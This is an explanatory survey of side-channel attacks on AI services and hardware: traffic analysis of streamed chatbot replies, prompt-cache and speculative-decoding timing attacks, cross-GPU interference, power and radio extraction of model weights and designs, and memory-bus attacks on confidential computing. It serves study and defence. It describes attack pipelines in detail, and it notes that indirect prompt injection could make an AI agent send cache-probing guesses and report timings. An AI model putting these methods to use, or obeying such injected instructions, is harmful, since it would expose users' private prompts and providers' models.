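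Zhang, Wu and colleagues assume an observer who only watches the victim's connection but knows which application the victim uses. As an ordinary customer, the observer sends that application thousands of similar questions and records both the text and the traffic. The researchers turned a medical and a legal dataset into questions about symptoms and contract clauses, with ten topics in each. They then trained a neural network to identify the topic from the traffic of six set-ups, including DeepSeek's chatbot and API and two applications built on GPT-4o. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The accuracy of the network's first guess ranged from 73% (medical questions through the GPT-4o API) to 98% (medical questions to DeepSeek's chatbot). In a harder legal test on GPT-4o, with 100 topics of very unequal frequency, it was right for 92% of chatbot conversations and 80% of API conversations.

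NetEcho then tries to recover the text, in four steps:

1. It searches the collector's own recordings for conversations whose traffic resembles the victim's.
2. A language model on the collector's machine writes a reply on the same subject, choosing only words that fit the recorded lengths.
3. A reasoning model looks at the similar conversations and the reconstructed reply, and guesses the question.
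4. The collector puts the guessed question to the real service and compares the new traffic with the victim's. Better matches go into the database for the next round.

After three rounds, the average success rate on 1,200 conversations was 95%. This took about $55 in fees and roughly 150 hours of computing on graphics chips.

That rate is weaker evidence of successful reconstruction than it appears, because a typical look-alike conversation retrieved in step 1 would have passed before any reconstruction. A recovery counted as successful if the question and reply together were at least 50% similar to the originals, a threshold borrowed from Weiss and colleagues. In the medical data, the look-alikes' replies already scored 0.86 on average and their questions 0.94, because the questions all followed the same template. In the legal data, the replies scored 0.84 and the questions 0.47.

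Comparing the texts character by character is more informative. In the legal data, similarity between the recovered and real replies rose from 0.42 to between 0.49 and 0.94, depending on the set-up. In the medical data, it rose from 0.32 to between 0.33 and 0.85. Some set-ups therefore leak enough for a collector to recover much of the wording, at least when the collector already has thousands of conversations of the same form. A lawyer who types freely about an unusual deal would be a harder target than anyone in this experiment, although the rarest kinds of legal question in the test still leaked a lot.

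### A common benchmark

These studies used different services, topics and measures of success, so their numbers can't be compared directly. In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published a common set of traffic recordings in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts in six categories, such as coding, mathematics and summarising, to ten models 100 times each, for a total of 60,000 conversations. They also recorded teams of two to five AI agents working on ten kinds of task, from bargaining to contract analysis. An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in several steps. The observer sees only the time, size and direction of each packet. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

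| What the observer infers | Figure in the abstract | Figure in the detailed results | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models replied | 97.7% | 95.7% | 10% |
| Which of six categories the prompt belongs to | 76.7% | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Which of ten tasks a team of agents is doing | up to 90.7% | 85.3% to 86.0% | 10% |

The abstract and the detailed results also give different numbers of agent runs, 2,838 and 3,970, so they may describe different versions of the analysis. Even the lower figures are far above chance. The test of prompt categories is the most careful of the three. Request length alone gave 51.7%, because some categories had longer prompts. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore removed the requests and reached 67.4% from the replies alone, on prompts the classifier had not trained on. The classifier confused coding with mathematics more often than any other pair, because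 the replies have a similar rhythm. The test used only sixty prompts, which is a small sample of what people ask.

In all three tests, the classifier has to pick from a closed list of labels, so it would give a wrong name to any model outside the list. The study doesn't measure how often that would happen. Accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidate models to 92.2% with 20. In a separate test, rewording the prompts cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. For the agent teams, accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on one way of organising the team and tested on another.

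The title refers to cloud services, but the researchers ran the models on their own server, which further limits the findings. The models had about 3 to 15 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and no provider had padded the traffic. The recordings of agent teams come from a connection inside a single machine, so they contain none of the delays of a real network.

Some of what the classifier learned may also be trivial. The smallest burst of data in a reply hardly varied for a given model and took eight different values across the ten models. Including the model's name in every packet, for example, could produce this pattern through the length of the name alone, and the provider could quickly remove that leak. An observer may not need the fingerprint, because the network address already shows which company's service the user has contacted. Identifying the model matters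 more when one company hosts many models at the same address.

### What traffic reveals about agents and their users

Agents leave more distinctive traffic than chatbots do. An agent that searches the web produces one burst of traffic while it retrieves pages and another while it summarises them. An image-generating agent sends a short description, pauses, and then delivers a large file. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system built to recognise such patterns. The researchers recorded traffic from 50 agents and trained a neural network on the number of packets and the amount of data in each slice of time.

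AgentPrint was 94.1% accurate at identifying which of five behaviours an agent was engaged in. It identified the agent itself with an F1 score of 0.866 (F1 combines precision and recall in a number between 0 and 1). The median score stayed above 0.80 when the traffic also included agents outside the list, which is a better test than a closed list. However, the recordings still favoured the classifier, because Zhang, Deng and colleagues wrote prompts that would trigger each agent's main function. They did this because an email-writing agent behaves like any other chatbot when it gets a casual question about health, but real users ask plenty of casual questions.

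The agents a person uses can suggest their occupation. For example, a diagnostic agent points to a doctor and a debugging agent to a programmer. The team simulated users from an American database of 923 occupations, sorted into 12 groups, and used AgentPrint to predict the three most likely groups for each user. The three predictions included the right group for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where AI use is likely, and for 58.9% across all 923 occupations. Picking three groups at random would include the right one 25% of the time. In a check based on the agents that 49 real people preferred to use, the figure was 69.1%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A broad occupational group adds little if the observer already knows the person's employer, but it could help to pick out the one engineer or doctor in a large building.

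A company's security staff might want the same ability, to find AI tools that employees use without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) evaluates traffic analysis for this purpose. It points out that the method requires a recording point on the network path and a trained model for every agent and provider, and gives only a probability that doesn't identify the user or the program. Intelligence services face the same requirements and limitations, although one with access to a large network could spread the effort over millions of users. The work has to be repeated whenever a provider changes its model or packet format.

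### Padding, batching and false packets

Providers can disguise packet sizes by padding each packet with random filler. With up to 30 bytes of filler per packet, the six packets of the reply about the buyer's risk could have almost any order of sizes, and an observer with only one recording can't separate filler from text. Padding adds data and changes the format that applications expect. The number of packets, their timing and the approximate length of the whole reply remain visible.

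In McDonald and Bar Or's test on GPT-4o mini, padding reduced the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft nevertheless no longer considers the attack a practical risk on its servers. This can be consistent with the test result, because a classifier can score above 90% and still have very poor precision when targets are rare. In the main experiment, the same model without padding scored 93.4%, and its projected precision at 10% recall was 2.3%. Judged by projected precision, though, several of the unprotected models posed less of a practical risk than the announcement suggested.

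How much padding helps also depends on what the timing reveals. In the NetEcho experiments, an observer using only the number of tokens in each burst identified topics on GPT-4o about as well as by guessing. On DeepSeek's API, the same information was enough to identify 73% of medical and 54% of legal conversations. DeepSeek's models can predict several tokens at once, and how many they produce depends on the text. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, a collection of abstracts by Schneier, shows that speculative decoding, a related shortcut, also leaks information through timing. Caches leak information this way too.

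Batching means sending several tokens together. McDonald and Bar Or simulated batches of five and found that they removed most of the leak for most of the models they tried, but GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and they could not explain why. In real services, Alibaba's Qwen models sent 4.4 tokens per packet and still scored 99%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 and scored 83.5%. Larger batches also make users wait longer. At 50 tokens a second, a batch of five delays the first words by a tenth of a second, and a batch of 55 by more than a second. Sending the entire reply at once would remove the sequence of token lengths, but the user would wait ten seconds for a 500-token answer.

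A provider can also inject false packets among the real ones. This doesn't delay the reply, but in McDonald and Bar Or's version it doubled or tripled the traffic. The score of a classifier that used packet sizes dropped from 90.0% to 72.1% on Grok 3 mini but did not drop on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Zhang, Wu and colleagues inserted copies of real packets instead. On DeepSeek's API, adding 20% more packets made almost no difference to the legal test, while doubling the number cut accuracy from about 94% to 12%, close to chance. A collector who trained on traffic with false packets might do better. The strongest protection is to send packets of equal size at a fixed rate, which also adds the most data and delay.

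Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, added random padding in 2024 in response to Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or notified 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some others declined, and some never answered. When the research became public in November, there was no sign that anyone had used the method against real users, according to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, though passive recording would leave few signs. Users can partly protect themselves by turning streaming off where the service allows it, or by using a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through an encrypted tunnel. A VPN hides the destination from a café's Wi-Fi, but the VPN company and the networks beyond it can still record the packets.

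The chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves had the best protection in the NetEcho survey. They combined batching with padding, so an observer saw only blocks of several thousand bytes, and the team did not attack them. But many people reach the same models through another company's product. The pipeline lawyer may use an assistant from a legal software firm. The firm's server receives the reply from the model's provider in batches, splits it into tokens and sends them to the lawyer's browser one at a time. Zhang, Wu and colleagues built a chatbot of this kind on GPT-4o with a common web framework. Their classifier identified the topic of 92% of its medical conversations and 89% of its legal ones, compared with 73% and 81% for the provider's API. To fix this, the software firm would have to add its own padding, which the popular chatbot frameworks did not offer.

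## Experiments on shared servers: response times and caches

Recording someone's encrypted traffic requires a position on the network between the user and the service. Another customer of the service needs only an account and a way to time responses, as long as one customer's requests affect how quickly the server answers another's. This happens when providers save money by reusing work across customers' requests.

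### Why a familiar opening gets a faster answer

Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt. For each token it computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to produce later tokens. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts open with the same 5,000 tokens, the server can store the keys and values from the first and load them for the second, which is called prompt caching. A prompt that matches a stored opening is a cache hit, and one that doesn't is a miss. The match has to start at the first token, so a prompt with a different first word is a miss.

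Caching saves a lot of computation because applications send the same hidden instructions with every request and resend the conversation at every turn. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that in late 2024 Anthropic kept cached prompt openings for five minutes, OpenAI for five to ten minutes and Google for an hour by default.

A collector can send a guess and time the first token of the reply. Suppose a service takes 400 milliseconds on average to start answering after a miss and 300 after a hit, and that network delays and other customers' requests give both times a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. (These figures are invented.) The best rule is to call anything under 350 milliseconds a hit. If the collector averages n independent measurements, the chance of error is:

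error = Φ(−d√n / 2)

Here d is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and d is 1 in this case. A guess based on one measurement is wrong 31% of the time, and a guess based on the average of 16 measurements is wrong 2.3% of the time.

However, a collector usually can't take 16 measurements of the same guess. The first measurement puts the guess into the cache, so the other 15 are hits whether or not anyone else sent that text.

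### Guessing another customer's prompt

Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the guess each time. They built a medical consultation service with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on their own machines. Patients filled in six fields, including age, disease history and symptoms, and the service put the answers into a fixed template. The attacker was an ordinary user who knew the form and whose requests reached the same machine as the victim's.

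The time needed to process a prompt of n tokens, of which k are already stored, is roughly proportional to n(n − k), so an attacker can estimate from the delay how much of a guess matched. The attacker first tried different ages with random text in the later fields, and after a hit kept that age and moved on to the next field. Software trained on about 16,000 records from real patient-doctor conversations suggested likely diseases and symptoms. The attacker had to work field by field because the form had more than 2 × 10⁴² possible contents, while a limit of 5,000 requests a minute for five minutes allowed only 25,000 guesses.

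The attack recovered the exact disease in 62% of cases, the exact symptoms in 13.5% and the complete input in 12.5%. Zheng and colleagues also attacked semantic caches, which store whole answers and return them to anyone who asks a similar question. When the cache has a match, the model doesn't run, so the time difference is much larger. Their success rate at recovering the meaning of legal questions ranged from 43% to 100%.

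*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) says that this attack and two similar ones, PromptPeek and EarlyBird, reconstruct prompts with a 100% success rate, which clearly overstates Zheng and colleagues' results. EarlyBird's test conditions also favored the attacker. Gu, Li and colleagues point out in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) that its prompt extraction ran locally with no network delay, required clearing the cache between measurements, and took more than 200 measurements per token on average.

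### The audit of commercial services

Gu and colleagues tested 17 API providers in September and October 2024. They controlled both the "victim" and the "attacker" account, so they could use new text for every measurement. To produce a hit, the victim account sent 5,000 random letters, and the attacker account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. To produce a miss, they sent entirely new letters. They collected 250 response times of each kind in random order and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the shares of hits and misses that have arrived by any time t:

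D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

In the invented example, 69% of hits and 31% of misses arrive within 350 milliseconds, so D is about 0.38. With 250 hits and 250 misses measured, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a trillion audits. An auditor can be practically certain that a service shares its cache, even though a collector guessing hit or miss from one measurement would be wrong almost a third of the time.

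The audit found caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache among all customers for at least one model: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did so only for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. The audit also revealed an unpublished detail of that model's design, because reusing the stored start of a prompt works only in some architectures. After Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024, at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

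The team couldn't extract unknown prompts because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong token ruins every later guess. Checking for a known document is more realistic. If the provider shared its cache, a rival bidder with a copy of the pipeline lawyer's draft contract could have tested whether another user of the same application had submitted it in the past few minutes.

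Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Isonomy* that providers now share caches only within an account, but argue that this is still too wide. If the lawyer's software firm sends all its customers' requests through one account, a rival law firm that uses the same software may share the lawyer's cache. A collector could also probe the cache with a stolen API key, or use indirect prompt injection to make an AI agent inside the account send guesses and report the timings.

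### How much a busy server hides

In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured the cache signal on a vLLM server that real people were using throughout. With only their traffic, d was 0.78. When two simulated users also sent requests continuously, it fell to 0.21. By the formula above, keeping the error rate at 2.3% would take about 26 measurements in the first condition and 360 in the second. Raising the number of simulated users to four or eight made no further statistically detectable difference. The server ran a small model on one chip, so these numbers don't transfer directly to a commercial service with many machines.

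The 2024 audit shows that cache hits can be detected from response times even amid commercial traffic. For most of the services where Gu and colleagues found caching, they identified hits with an average precision of around 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They used long prompts, though, and precision fell towards chance as prompts became very short.

A cache hit also lets the server start other customers' requests sooner, which could reveal the hit indirectly. Sun and Xiao tested whether customers can detect each other's work at all. They sent Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a prompt of either at least 98,000 tokens or just 64, with short requests immediately before and after it. They scored how well response times revealed the prompt's length, from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. The prompt's own response time scored 0.79 to 0.997, while those of the short requests scored about zero,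 with upper bounds of 0.019 to 0.037. This is good evidence against the indirect leak on the models and routes they tested. It doesn't rule out a direct leak, in which collectors time their own guesses.

### Why easy text arrives faster

Speculative decoding leaks information even when customers share nothing. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes about as long as producing one token. Suppose the small model needs 2 milliseconds per token and the large model 40 per pass (invented figures again). If the large model accepts five drafted tokens, the user gets all five after 50 milliseconds, but if it rejects the first, the user gets only one replacement token in that time. Standard contract wording therefore arrives faster than an unusual price formula, because it is easier to draft.

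The collector here again passively observes network traffic, after practising on the same service as a customer. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on easy and hard requests, but that GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 was twice as fast on easy ones, such as counting to 100. From traffic to the ChatGPT website, they distinguished medical from programming questions about 80% of the time and identified the reply's language, out of ten, about half the time. Some of these results required packet sizes as well as timing. The accuracy of a classifier trained on GPT-3.5 fell to chance within a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

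A collector who can add text to the victim's prompt can learn more. Carlini and Nasr tested this on open models by appending a yes-or-no question about the first digit of a secret number. They searched for a wording that made the small draft model always answer "no" while the large model usually answered correctly. If the true answer was "yes", the large model rejected the draft and the second token came late. The best wording worked 97% of the time. The attacker never saw the reply, but did need some control over the application that sent the prompt.

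These commercial results come from models that are several generations old. Later researchers looked for steadier signals. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used packet sizes to estimate how many tokens each step had produced, because network congestion disturbs sizes less than timing. On a remote vLLM server, their attack was 77.6% accurate at identifying which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. When they set the model to vary its wording more, accuracy fell to 24%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing. *Time Will Tell* (2024) relies on the number of tokens in the reply, which affects response time even if a provider turns off caching and speculative decoding.

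### Neighbours on the same machine

Cloud companies also rent out processors on which customers run their own models, and several customers, or tenants, may share one machine. To spy on a tenant through the shared machine, a collector must get a program onto it, which is much harder than opening an account with an AI service.

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) studied a matrix-multiplication unit built into recent Intel server processors. The processor gradually switches off an idle unit. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit is on and up to 20,000 if it is fully off. A collector's program on the same core can time one multiplication, and a fast result means that another program used the unit a moment earlier.

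Some models stop computing early when their confidence is high, which tends to happen with text from their training data. By detecting early stops, the team could tell with 81% accuracy whether a text had been in a model's training data. It could also tell with 100% accuracy which of two specialised parts of a model had processed an input, but only if the parts differed by at least eight layers. With a two-layer difference, accuracy was 46%, no better than guessing. The team used small models it had built for the purpose, one of them trained on just 784 sentences.

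Timing the unit from another computer also works, but extremely slowly. Kalyanapu and colleagues could extract one bit every 15 seconds over a local network when the victim's software already contained a Spectre-type flaw, which lets an outsider influence what the processor does with secret data. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take about an hour, and two terabytes of model weights would take more than seven million years.

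Separate graphics chips (GPUs) don't fully isolate tenants either. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that two GPUs can interfere with each other through the controller that manages the computer's main memory. The collector rents one GPU and repeatedly times reads from their own memory. When a model on the other GPU writes heavily to main memory, those reads slow down by a few billionths of a second, and how long the slowdown lasts indicates the length of the reply. The correlation with the true length reached 0.99 when the software correctly separated one request from the next, which it did in six of nine trials with the larger models.

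The same signal sometimes revealed that a model had refused a request, because refusals are often short. This didn't work on a Mistral model that answered prohibited questions at full length. The method also required the victim to write to main memory continuously, as models do when they are too big for their GPU, and to leave about two seconds between requests. A standard production set-up, vLLM with a separate caching program, leaked nothing in four tests. A busy commercial server that handles many conversations at once would be a poor target for this method.

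### Defences and what they cost

| Defence | Leak it addresses | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate cache for each account | Hits between accounts | About 5% of throughput (Sun and Xiao) |
| A shared cache with delayed hits | Hits between any two requests | About 2% of throughput, and up to 0.25 seconds more waiting at the 90th percentile (Sun and Xiao) |
| One token every 80 milliseconds | Timing of speculative decoding | Under 10% more data, 4 to 13 milliseconds' delay per token (Carlini and Nasr) |
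| Intel's matrix unit always awake | Timing of that unit | Up to 12% more power (Kalyanapu and colleagues) |
| Intel's matrix unit always asleep | Timing of that unit | Up to 35% slower (Kalyanapu and colleagues) |
| Tenants on separate memory controllers | Timing between GPUs | Not measured (Song and colleagues) |

Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to lose little of the benefit of caching, because different users seldom send prompts with long identical openings. Customers who share an agent's instructions or a set of documents are more likely to send such prompts. If responses to cache hits are delayed, the provider still saves computation, but the customer no longer gets a faster answer.

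The right delay is also hard to choose, because a provider with many machines tends to send a request to the one that already holds its opening, so a hit and a miss may wait in different queues. Sun and Xiao's system estimates when the reply would have been ready on the machine that would have handled a miss, and holds the reply until about then. In tests on eight GPUs, this cut the collector's score from as much as 0.98 to 0.07 or less. *Mirage* (2026) proposes disguising response times only after a pattern of suspicious probing appears, which would spare ordinary users the delay. But a collector may need only one well-chosen guess, so Sun and Xiao reject defences that leave the first guess unprotected.

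In June 2024, Lenovo released a firmware update for the Intel unit that blocks the most serious variants. A customer can avoid every leak between tenants by renting a whole machine, but must then pay for it even when it sits idle. A passive observer can still time the replies as they cross the network.

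## Experiments on hardware: power, radio emissions, memory and captured devices

A collector needs only an account to run timing attacks on a shared server. A collector who can get near the machine, or take it away, can measure the chip itself and read the memory beside it. Researchers have tried both, mostly on small devices bought for the purpose.

### Why a chip's power use depends on its data

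A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage, and it draws a small burst of current to change a bit but almost none to leave it alone. When the chip overwrites a number in a register, a small store for intermediate results, the current depends on how many bits differ between the old number and the new one. Going from 0000 to 1111 changes four bits, so it draws more current than going from 0000 to 0001, which changes one. A changing current produces a changing magnetic field, so a small coil held over the chip can pick up much the same information as a meter on its power supply.

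Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, divide the power a chip draws into four parts:

P_total = P_data + P_op + P_const + P_noise

P_data depends on the numbers in the calculation, P_op on the kind of operation and P_noise on random disturbances, while P_const stays the same. A collector who wants a model's design looks for differences between operations, because a large multiplication has a different power pattern from a simple comparison. A collector who wants the weights has to measure the much smaller differences that come from the data.

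### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

The standard method for finding weights is correlation power analysis. The collector has to know the inputs, for instance by feeding images to a camera they own. For each value a weight could have, they work out what the chip would store and how many bits would change. They run the chip on many inputs, measure the signal each time, and keep the value whose predicted bit changes rise and fall most closely with the measurements.

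Suppose the weight is either 3 or 5, and the register holds zero before each multiplication. The number of changed bits is then the number of ones in the product. (The measurements here are invented.)

| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | Ones | Product if the weight is 5 | Ones | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11 in binary) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 5.3 |
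| 5 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 27 (11011) | 4 | 45 (101101) | 4 | 7.2 |

The correlation between prediction and measurement is 0.98 for a weight of 3 and 0.43 for a weight of 5, so the collector keeps 3. A weight of 6 would be harder to rule out. Doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end, so 6 produces the same number of ones as 3 for every input. Brosch and colleagues found that the candidates are easier to tell apart at a later step, after the chip has added several products together. This requires more guesses, since one 8-bit weight has 256 possible values and two have 65,536 combinations.

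The experiment used a reconfigurable chip, running at only 1 MHz to make the measurements easier. With a single multiplier running, about 20,000 measurements were enough to recover two weights. With about eight running at once, 100,000 measurements were not enough, because the other multipliers drowned out the signal from the target. AI accelerators run far more than eight, so a meter on the power cable is of little use for reading their weights, and the collector has to hold a probe over a small part of the chip instead.

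### From smart cards to the design of a whole network

Eavesdropping on electromagnetic emissions goes back to the Second World War, according to *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), and in the 1990s researchers began using side channels to extract secret keys from smart cards. In 2019 Lejla Batina and colleagues applied the method to neural networks running on microcontrollers, the cheap processors found in household appliances. Later papers disagree about how much Batina's team recovered. Brosch and colleagues describe a full reconstruction, including the biases (constants that a network adds to its sums). Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, list the biases among the parts not recovered, along with the weights on a 32-bit chip. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) extended the search for a network's design to the magnetic field of a GPU.

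Kurian and colleagues attacked the Edge TPU, a Google accelerator that runs models on small devices. They tried to recover only the model's design, meaning the type, size and settings of each layer. They took the fan and heat sink off a development board, scanned the chip in a 10-by-10 grid to find the spot with the strongest signal, and recorded the emissions there while an unknown model ran.

They then worked through the model one layer at a time. For the first layer, they ran each of about 5,500 possible configurations on the board, recorded the emissions, and compared each recording with the unknown model's at different time offsets to find the best match. They kept that layer in place and tried every configuration of the second layer after it. They had to go in order because a layer's emissions depend on how much data the earlier layers pass to it. Recording every possible pair of layers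 in advance would have required about 25 million recordings.

On 18 public vision models with 28 to 242 layers, the method got an average of 99.91% of the settings right, and it made no mistakes on 14 of the models. In one error, it counted 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. Each layer took about three hours, or about three and a half days for the smallest model and a month for the largest.

Most of these models have branches that split and rejoin. Kurian and colleagues assumed that the collector would correctly guess which layers feed each join, so the score does not cover that step. Their published list of configurations also omits filters one pixel wide, which ResNet-50 and the MobileNet models use in many of their layers. The search that produced the score was therefore presumably wider and slower than the one they describe.

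The technique NC State announced in *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* recovers a model's design but not its weights. The announcement presents this as the theft of an AI model, but a collector would still have to train the network. The design is useful mainly when a product adapts a public model, because an attacker can use it to work out which public model to practise on.

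In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used emissions from the same chip, an Edge TPU, to reconstruct images it was processing. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses power measurements to find out whether a particular sample was in a model's training data.

### Weights from graphics chips

*BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered weights from Nvidia's small Jetson boards, which manufacturers build into robots and cameras. The attack guessed weights, predicted the chip's activity for each guess, and correlated those predictions with the chip's emissions. GPUs run many computations at once, which should protect them well against such attacks. *BarraCUDA* needed millions of measurements, partly because it predicted the activity of only one thread and treated everything else as noise.

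Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, turned some of that noise into signal. In a GPU's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, one weight meets 16 different inputs at the same moment. A collector who knows the inputs can predict the bit changes in all 16 results and compare their sum with the measurement:

predicted signal = Σ (bits changed in result i), for i = 1 to 16

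The calculation uses the same weight again later, and combining two or three of those moments further reduces the number of measurements needed. Horvath and colleagues ran two different experiments, one with a probe almost touching the chip (the near field) and one with an antenna some distance away (the far field).

| | Near field | Far field |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Jetson Orin Nano | RTX 4090, a graphics card for desktop computers |
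| Model | Image network with two layers | Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model |
| Distance | Probe directly over the bare chip | 25 cm, and 100 cm with glass in between |
| Measurements | 100,000 or 300,000 per weight on average (the paper gives both) | 2 million at 100 cm |
| Recovered | All 288 weights of the first layer | The number of tokens generated, and one of three test weights exactly |

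In the near-field experiment, each result depended on four weights. Horvath and colleagues set three of the four inputs to zero to attack one weight at a time. A collector can do this only by choosing the network's inputs. In their best example, the correct value ranked first after about 10,000 measurements. They did not attack the second layer.

The far-field experiment relied on the chip's clock, which gives off a radio signal at 2,565 MHz. The chip's computation makes this signal slightly stronger or weaker, much like the variations in an AM radio signal. The number of tokens was easy to see in these variations because the model makes one pass for each token.

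Weights were much harder to recover. Each result depended on eight of them, and Horvath and colleagues assumed that the collector already knew seven, which left 5,106 plausible values for the eighth. They ran 4,000 inputs 500 times each and averaged the repeats. For three weights measured from a metre away, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. A random ranking would put the correct value in the top twelve about once in 425 attempts, so the signal is probably real, but these are selected examples and the paper gives no overall success rate. At 25 cm without glass, half as many measurements gave better results.

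A collector who didn't know the other seven weights would face up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, about 18 trillion, for every weight. Even that estimate assumes more control over the inputs than a language model allows. Horvath and colleagues accept that the far-field attack isn't practical yet. They suggest that the most exposed developers are those who adapt a public model by changing a small share of its weights, because a collector would need to recover only those weights. In a large model, there can still be millions of them.

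*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that aims to recover the user's text instead. The attack targets the last step of each pass, in which the chip scores every possible next token. It uses the emissions from that step to try to estimate the model's internal state and, from that, the text.

A metal enclosure would stop emissions from reaching a distant antenna, but it wouldn't protect against someone who can open it. The usual defences against measurements taken close to the chip shuffle the order of the calculations or mix random numbers into them, and most of these require new hardware. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) describe a defence that works on existing Edge TPUs. The developer trains several versions of each layer, with different weights that do the same job, and the device picks among them at random on each run. At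 the strongest setting, this pushed the leak below the usual detection threshold in most of the network and changed accuracy by less than 1%. The model's size and running time grow with the number of versions.

### What confidential computing protects, and what it costs

On an ordinary rented server, whoever controls the operating system can read the weights and the users' questions from memory without a probe. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the main processor encrypt the customer's data in memory with a key that the server's operator never holds. Nvidia has extended this protection to its AI chips since the Hopper generation by encrypting the data that passes between them and the main processor. Its newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the data they send to one another.

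Before handing over the weights, the model's owner asks the machine for an attestation, a signed report of which software it is running. The signature depends on keys that the manufacturer built into the chips. If the report is in order, the owner releases the key that unlocks the model.

Published accounts differ on whether model weights are encrypted in the GPU's own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that they are, but it measured only speed and took the protection as given. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that the weights are unencrypted because the chip has to read them constantly, and that access controls guard them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), which examined Nvidia's H100, gives the same account. The memory sits in the same package as the processor,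 and cutting the package open to probe it may well destroy the chip. Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks.

Jain and colleagues report that most AI services still run without confidential computing, and blame a slowdown of roughly 10 to 20%. Newer measurements are lower. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites 4 to 8% for the H100. On eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid compared the same work with the protection on and off:

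- answering requests with well-configured software was about 1 to 3% slower
- answering requests with common software as shipped was 30 to 40% slower
- training was 10 to 13% slower, because the chips exchange so much encrypted data

The gap between the first two figures comes mostly from the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU, which adds about 12 millionths of a second to each command. A language model can need nearly 200 commands per token, but software can record the whole sequence once and send it as a single command. In a test program that imitated a language model, this reduced the penalty from 141% to 4%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, though they also publish high ones.

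### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the encrypted memory of server processors: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness. Until the encryption key changes, identical data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. If an address can hold only "yes" or "no", a collector who has learned the encrypted form of each can read that address from then on without the key.

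In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this against the program that signs Intel's attestations. While signing, the program looks up entries in a table, and its secret key determines which ones. The team recorded the encrypted form of each entry as the program filled the table. By matching the later lookups against these records, they recovered the key from a single signature.

They could then sign an attestation for a machine with no protection. They also presented a different computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and ran AI programs unprotected while making them appear protected. A model's owner who trusted those attestations would have given them the weights.

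The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier researchers had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up. The access is harder to get, because the team had to open the server, install the interposer and modify the operating system so that the data they wanted went through the one memory channel they could watch. A server's operator or an insider with the operator's rights can do all this, but a visitor with five minutes alone in the server room can't.

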